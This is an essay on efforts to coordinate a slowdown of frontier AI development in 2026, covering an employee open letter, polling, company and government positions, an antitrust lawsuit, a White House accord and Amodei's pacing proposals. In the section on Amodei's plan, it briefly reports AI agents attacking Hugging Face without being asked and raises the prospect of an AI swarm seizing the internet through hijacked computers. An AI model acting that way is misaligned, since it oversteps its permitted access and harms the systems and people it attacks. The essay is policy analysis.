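A conditional promise to slow AI development would help only developers that want to slow down together. Hockey players showed they wanted a helmet rule by voting for one in secret. AI developers and governments have held no such vote, so outsiders have to infer what they want from what they say, ask of others and do themselves. A company may call for a slowdown because it would join one, because it hopes a rule will hold back its rivals, or because the call makes its products sound powerful.

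### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They thought AI systems might soon take over AI research, and saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

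The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A day after it appeared, thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatures and that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

Support varied between companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. By a rough count that thezvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by then, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Many of the employees who hadn't signed may not have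 seen the statement yet, so the missing signatures are weak evidence of opposition.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that the world will need to slow down within a few years. If being able to slow down would then bring a benefit of 100, and preparing now does a harm of 5, preparing brings a net benefit of 15 on average. The engineer should therefore sign, even if a slowdown today would be a mistake.

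The signatories' comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Gao is clearly willing to slow down if others do too. The other two would also have to be convinced that the danger had grown.

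Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording hid these differences. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, while many signatories meant the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

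Critics also suspected that the signatories wanted to shut out competitors or advertise their products. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) answered that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who signed was sincere. As a Google engineer, he can judge his acquaintances' motives, but not those of the companies that employ them, and signing did not commit any employer to anything.

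At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. In September, Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for pacing AI development.

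These statements fit a stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes, because they do not show whether a developer would cheat once the others had slowed. According to Nolan, the labs want neutral rules that the government backs and can verify, which suggests they do not trust each other to comply.

### What the polls ask

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". A year earlier, 77 per cent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025).

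Neither result shows what people would want if other countries carried on. A September 2026 poll of 2,051 Americans, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), came closer to showing this. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. They can have both only if China slows down too and accepts staying behind. Someone who holds both views would support a joint slowdown that preserved the American lead, but might reject one that let China catch up.

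In a June 2024 poll that posed the choice more directly, half of US voters wanted their country to use its lead to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, while 23 per cent wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for caution, and much has changed since.

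To find out who is conditionally willing, a pollster could ask people about three slowdowns: one their country makes whatever others do, one every leading country makes, and one that binds only the others. A conditionally willing person would reject the first and accept the second. Someone who accepted only the third would just want rivals to stop. For *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), researchers asked separately about regulation that slows AI development and a global ban on data centres big enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The ban would bind rivals too, but it is also far harsher, so comparing the answers would not show how much other countries' participation matters.

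Expert surveys can also show concern about AI risks without showing support for a slowdown. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But a researcher can be concerned and still think that a slowdown would do more harm than good. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best ways to address them. According to the paper, many of the answers would probably contradict each other for now, but beliefs will hopefully converge as the risks become more apparent.

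### Companies that would rather decide alone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safety requires. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, without asking others to wait. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg again argued later that month that companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand would push them to ensure safety.

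Zuckerberg denies premise 4 of the argument, that a company loses by slowing down alone, but he does not object to slowing down as such. He argues that users will avoid AI agents that do not follow their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). If these pressures were enough, each lab would choose a safe pace for its own benefit, and nobody would need an agreement.

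These incentives are real but limited. Customers can notice when an agent ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to care about harm to strangers, and they can't see faults that appear only in more powerful systems. Liability cannot cost a company more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a delay that costs it $15 billion would make a $20 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely. The delay would save the world $200 billion on average but the company's owners only $10 billion, which is less than it costs them, so the company doesn't delay.

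Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves itself), and that other labs could do the same. Such a commitment might slow research somewhat, but in Gan's scenario even halving the computing power for research gained little time.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also sees little need for a slowdown. He considers safety an engineering problem and thinks the market will hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Nvidia would lose chip sales if AI companies slowed down together, so it could reasonably prefer that they keep racing even if Huang believed the danger was serious.

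Not everyone at Meta shares these views. Its chief scientist and dozens of other employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". A company can therefore reject a joint slowdown even when some of its senior researchers want to prepare for one.

### Washington

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is a reason not to slow down alone, and it would disappear if China slowed down too. But Trump has also called the danger a "hoax". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in a phone call to Huang on 14 September, he said that robots would not take over and that the United States must beat China. Someone who thinks there is no danger has nothing to gain from a slowdown, even one that China joins and inspectors can verify.

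His administration has been more cautious than these remarks suggest. In the two months before the employees' letter, it restricted the release of several advanced models. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Later in September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials evidently take some of the dangers seriously, but holding back a model that might help an enemy is different from slowing development of the next one.

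Other American officials openly want a slowdown. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading labs to agree at once on a framework for pacing their work. They can regulate companies in their own states but cannot negotiate with China, which matters most to the president.

### Beijing

China's government rejected the American appeals on the day of Trump's phone call to Huang. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance.

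That suspicion had some basis in Amodei's proposal. He wanted a slowdown and international cooperation, but also a continued American lead and tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Suppose China values continuing the race at 3, because it has some chance of catching up, a slowdown that locks in the American lead at 2, and a slowdown that also lifts the chip controls at 4. It would reject the first slowdown and accept the second, so its refusal of Amodei's plan does not show whether it would slow down on better terms.

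Other evidence suggests that Beijing would be reluctant to slow down on almost any terms. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs quotes President Xi Jinping describing AI as "a new engine of world economic growth", and calls for openness and innovation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy without restricting progress. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI but does not speak for the government.

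China regulates AI strictly at home. Its cyberspace regulator has warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it, according to Mint. But Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that China's leaders treat domestic security and international competition separately, and are not inclined to accept outside limits on development. A shared fear of losing control could eventually give the two governments a common interest. So far, that fear has led China to control how its companies use AI, but not to seek a limit on how fast the technology advances.

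### Are their aims too far apart?

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in March 2026 that the main players' aims are fundamentally misaligned, so they do not share a wish to slow down. If that is right, better negotiation cannot produce a slowdown.

However, rivals can have opposed aims and still want to avoid the same outcome. Britain, the United States and Japan each wanted a stronger navy than the others, but they all preferred the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty to an unlimited contest. The argument holds as long as each actor would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced. The United States can want to lead and China can want to catch up, yet both can still prefer a joint stop if they think the race is dangerous enough. The objection defeats the argument only for actors who prefer the race, as Trump's and Gao's remarks suggest they do.

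A commenter in an online debate about AI risk objected on different grounds, arguing that competition does make companies go faster than they otherwise would, but probably not much faster than is best for everyone. People who build AI also live with its dangers and share in its benefits, which gives them reason to avoid recklessness. Export controls, tariffs and future regulation slow development, and politicians have reason to favour such restrictions because they can take the credit while the whole world suffers from the delay. The pace that is rational for each developer may therefore be close to the pace that is rational for all of them.

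The commenter's opponent in the debate replied that a developer considers only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create. Suppose a company's haste adds one percentage point to the chance that everybody dies. Its chief executive may accept that extra risk of dying in return for an enormous profit, but the expected loss for the world is about 80 million lives. The executive also disregards most of the benefits of haste to other people, such as earlier cures for diseases, so companies do not always go too fast. Whether they do depends on whether the disregarded harm outweighs the disregarded benefits, and people who disagree about the size of the danger will answer differently.

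The commenter suggested that if AI labs really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for limits on all of them while racing ahead in the meantime, and the commenter knew of no such lobbying. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing something close to it. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter and also warned in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that AI systems that speed up their own development would intensify competition between developers and nations. It wanted governments to be able to tell whether international coordination had become necessary. This is evidence against the commenter's view of those two companies, but it is not conclusive, because they mostly asked for the means to slow down later, and tighter export controls would mainly slow down their Chinese rivals.

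Even the commenter's opponent did not think that most companies or governments wanted to stop AI for good. He expected that leaders who believe they may build AI as capable as people would want a year or two for safety work if they had no competitors. "Wanting to stop" therefore overstates what most developers want. They may be willing to accept a delay under some conditions but still oppose an indefinite ban.

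### Could a few worried leaders just agree?

The four worried leaders in Grace's post are Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and she asks why they don't agree among themselves to slow down. All are rich, powerful and used to doing difficult things, and one was on a team that won the world championship in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she asks what would stop them from talking to him or offering him something he wants.

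Some of the replies she received concern how much power these leaders have. According to one, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis arguably get their power from investors, staff and parent companies, who support them because they make progress in AI. Musk owns more of his business but still needs investors who expect growth. A chief executive who agreed to a long stop might lose the job to someone who would restart the work. Anthropic's successful stock market listing shows that investors will tolerate a delay of several weeks, but that is much shorter than a stop of a year or more. According to the same reply, Xi's power probably depends least on AI, so he might find it easiest to keep a promise to stop.

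Others doubted that the leaders mean what they say. Technology executives who call their product a danger to the world also signal to investors that it is powerful. But Amodei accepted a six-week delay for his company, and an executive who was only advertising would have had little reason to do so. Leaders can also be sincere and still deceive themselves, since people rise to the top of this industry partly through their devotion to progress.

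Even leaders who sincerely want to slow down could keep racing because they distrust their rivals. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's most powerful system would almost certainly turn against people, while his own would have an even chance of being safe. If he expects the rival to continue, he may race to build his first. He could still be willing to stop if the rival stopped too, because he would no longer have this reason to race.

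One reply does contradict the premise that everyone wants to slow down. In its example, two companies can either share the future equally or race, and racing gives each a 49 per cent chance of winning everything, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster. A leader who values total victory at 100, half the world at 45 and defeat or disaster at zero would choose to race, because racing is worth 49 to him on average. He would prefer an agreement only if he thought the chance of disaster was above 10 per cent. Another reply held that the world's elites will not agree to stop until they feel real fear, which would change their minds in the same way, by raising their estimate of the danger.

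### How one refusal changes the choices of the rest

On the evidence so far, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably want to slow down if the slowdown is temporary and their main rivals join it. Meta, Nvidia and President Trump do not want to, if they mean what they say. China's government has rejected the slowdown that Americans proposed, and may or may not accept a different one.

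A single refusal can spread. Suppose there are five developers:

- A and B will each slow down if at least two others do.
- C will slow down if at least three others do.
- D will slow down only if all four others do.
- E refuses whatever happens.

All five could have slowed down together if E had agreed. Because E refuses, D does too. That leaves C with only two possible partners, which is too few for C, so C doesn't slow down. A and B then have only each other, so they don't slow down either, even though four of the five were willing. If C had needed only two others, A, B and C could have slowed down without D and E. Persuading E would bring in all five, but if E cannot be persuaded, it is still worth persuading C to accept a smaller group.

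When one party is expected to refuse, the others' promises also become harder to believe. If China seems certain to refuse, an American company can offer to slow down as soon as China does, because it expects never to have to. The offer would be better evidence of the company's willingness to slow down alongside its rivals if it depended only on rivals that might agree.

The American companies could slow down for a while even if China did not, because they are ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this choice for a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The table shows how the chance of a global catastrophe varies with how long the period of rapid AI progress would last at full speed.

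| | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

In either case, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. These percentages depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is, so they are not forecasts. In the model, a pause loses much of its benefit if the follower refuses to join, but the leader can still make a catastrophe far less likely.

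Whether the leader would want to pause alone depends on how much it minds coming second. With 18 months at full speed, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 20 per cent if both race and 71 per cent if the leader pauses. Even if it were certain to lose first place by pausing, the leader should pause if second place is worth more than about 28 per cent as much to it as first. A leader who thinks the danger is small has less reason to pause. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing reduced it to 2 per cent, second place would have to be worth about 97 per cent as much as first to justify pausing.

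A pause by the leader does not help much if the aim is to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a ban must be enforced globally. Such a ban would have to include both the United States and China.

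Governments may become more willing to slow down as they learn more about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that cooperation becomes easier as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. It also cautions that public concern does not necessarily change policy. In October 2026, for example, Trump still opposed a slowdown even though nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

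## What has stood in the way of a joint AI slowdown?

In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called publicly for slower development. Axios ran the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" By early December, some of them had promised to let outsiders inspect their work, but they had not agreed on a limit to the speed of development.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers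 much, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
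3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first of Amodei's three steps alone without giving up much, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The other two need cooperation from rivals or governments. Because laws take time to pass, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

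Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day, but they did not all support the same thing. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version of pacing would have left Amodei's main concern, AI that builds better AI, largely unaddressed, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one.

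thezvi reports that AI companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A developer has to show its work to prove that it is being careful, and some of that work gives it an advantage over its rivals.

### Talks about safety but not about speed

Amodei had asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety,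 not a broader agreement to slow down.

Antitrust law gives companies a reason not to discuss speed in such talks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that opponents can portray the deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research, offers only partial protection.

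A developer can slow down by itself without breaking this law, but it may lose its lead. Promising to slow down if its rivals do the same would reduce that loss. Conditional commitments of this kind made it less risky for Chinese families to stop binding feet. The law discourages such promises between developers, because a developer that makes one risks breaking the law if its rivals accept.

### The lawsuit

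On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes subscriptions less valuable. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide for itself to slow down for safety, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

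The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since the day Amodei's essay came out (Arab48, 2026). They seek damages and a court order against joint limits on development speed, computing power, training or release dates.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, so on their account the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

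To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to act together, not just that they held the same opinion. That may be hard, because none of the public replies named a speed, a date or a penalty. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which would be surprising if it had joined a cartel to slow AI development.

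If the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

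The plaintiffs ask for triple damages. If a slowdown made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to ten million people for a year, those subscribers would lose $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. That is small compared with the $17 billion that Anthropic alone took in during one quarter. The court order would matter more, because it could end a slowdown that the companies had spent months negotiating.

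No court had ruled on the claims when Arab48 reported on the case on 21 September. But a pending suit can affect what executives are willing to discuss, even if the plaintiffs lose, because anything one company tells another about how fast it plans to develop AI could become evidence.

### What antitrust officials have said

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that such measures could protect the big AI companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows companies to cooperate on safety, and offered a meeting to any leading lab with a concern. Mondaq reports that former officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption.

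Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. The same approach could cover faults in AI models, incident reports and defence methods. But Mondaq points out that release dates, training spending and the pace of innovation are much closer to what companies compete on, so the 2014 statement does not settle whether they may coordinate on those.

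New guidance would show how the government intended to enforce the law, and a court might find it persuasive. But it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, just as a friendly statement from Woodward's department would not have stopped the four subscribers.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a more limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal has gone into an annual defence bill. The exemption apparently would not protect companies that agree to slow down in response to a danger.

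According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. They met resistance from both. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. Some smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

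Lawyers disagree about how much joint action antitrust law prevents. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still open on 17 November, about whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

The request for a broad exemption suggests that some companies saw the law as an obstacle to a joint slowdown, even though OpenAI did not think it prevented safety talks. But the request doesn't show that they would have agreed on a pace if they had received the exemption, because a company that expects a refusal can ask without deciding how much it would slow down.

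### What the governments agreed to

A government can remove the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. President Trump did not want to do this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly to the refusal by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. This was a kind of side payment, in prestige rather than money.

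What Trump did support was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that he and six companies signed on 29 September. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set some dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form internal teams and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. They are also to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
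- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review whether it is complying.

These steps deal with the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but they put no limit on speed. That may be why the accord attracted such a wide range of companies. Meta and Nvidia, which see little need for a joint slowdown, signed alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Scott Barrett's model of environmental treaties also links broad membership to modest demands. The deadlines could still be useful later, because a company that already has auditors and internal controls could start complying with a speed limit sooner than one that has to create them.

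Trump was also willing to talk to China. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

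The two governments made no commitment to slow down. An incident channel is much easier to agree on, because each side can benefit from it without trusting the other to slow down. If a runaway AI system began attacking computers in both countries, a quick call could keep either government from blaming the other.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has urged a global pact. Countries would have to agree on what to limit, who may inspect a foreign data centre, and whether those that are behind may catch up first. Catching up is already in dispute, because Amodei wants to keep the chip controls on China. Britain can propose answers, but most of the strongest systems belong to American and Chinese companies, so Britain could not make up for either government's refusal to join.

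### The proposals of 30 November

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation. He argued that self-regulation was not enough because one company that broke the rules could endanger everybody. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five elements of the law he wants, which would apply only to developers of the most advanced models:

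1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
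4. **A waiting period.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. **Capability limits.** Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of each new level of capability before moving up to it. It would start by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

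The table compares these proposals with the White House accord. The entries on cost are an inference from the terms.

| | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | Who would check | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, later other countries too | Embedded evaluators | Those who slow down while others stay out |
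| Amodei, November | Use of new models to build the next, and capability that outruns safety | Frontier developers under US law | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Leading developers, who would reach the limits first |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed people | The whole industry | Not specified | The developer closest to each limit |
| White House accord | Models' access to computer systems, but not speed | The six signatories, voluntarily | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | The signatories, mostly in money |

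None of the proposals sets a numerical limit on how capable a model may be. Amodei would let an agency set the thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different labs calculate this score differently.

A limit is easier to support when its number is left open, because the companies don't yet know whom it will hurt. If they had a common scale, the leader's best model might score 100 and its rival's 80. A limit of 90 would stop the leader while the rival caught up, whereas a limit of 110 would let both continue and preserve the lead for a while. Both companies could want a limit and still spend months arguing over the number. The leader's score would keep rising during the talks, so any proposed number would soon be out of date.

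Amodei is willing to accept a limit, but in the second essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. thezvi would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether he fears stopping alone or thinks even a joint stop would be a mistake.

### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

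The waiting period is the only part of these plans that includes a number. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The effect of the wait would depend on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose developing the next model would take six months with the old model's help. The table shows how long it would take if a new model sped up the work but the company had to wait before using it.

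| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.0 months | 4.2 months | 5.0 months |
| 3 times | 2.0 months | 2.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 times | 0.6 months | 1.0 month | 3.3 months |

A 90-day wait makes development take a quarter longer when AI helps only a little, but more than five times as long when AI does most of the work. The rule would therefore burden companies relatively little at first and become much stricter just as AI took over its own development. This may make it easier to accept than a fixed cut in computing power, which would be a heavy burden from the first day.

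A company might get round the rule by training many slightly better models instead of a much more capable one, so the agency would have to define "much more capable" carefully. It would also have to prevent companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei might extend it, and Diario TI reports that he presents such voluntary measures as experiments. The choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 days is what one would expect from a company that fears waiting alone. With a threefold speed-up, a 14-day wait delays the next model by about nine days and a 90-day wait by about two months. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose a lead of a few months within a generation or two. If every company waited that long, none would lose ground to the others.

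A US law would not bind Chinese developers, however. If each generation of American models took two months longer, and Chinese developers kept the pace that American ones would otherwise have set, a six-month American lead would be gone after three generations. He calls for tighter controls on chip exports, and on China's remote use of data centres, partly to prevent this.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

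David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Critics made the same charge against the proposals of 2026. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies because only rich, established ones could afford to comply.

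Compliance does cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $100 million a year. Anthropic, which would take in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, would spend about 0.15 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 10 per cent. Amodei would exempt companies that do not work at the frontier, which would protect most start-ups, but one that hoped to challenge the leaders would still have to pay as soon as it got close to the frontier.

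Some of the proposed rules could instead hurt the leaders. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait only to models that advance the frontier. If the law worked the same way, the leader would have to pause after each advance, while a follower could catch up without waiting. If the law also required costly tests, the tests would help established companies, but the wait would hurt them.

Critics also question whether the inspectors would be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic. An evaluator that earns so much from one client has a reason not to upset it. A public agency could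 reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

That would require people to trust the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports.

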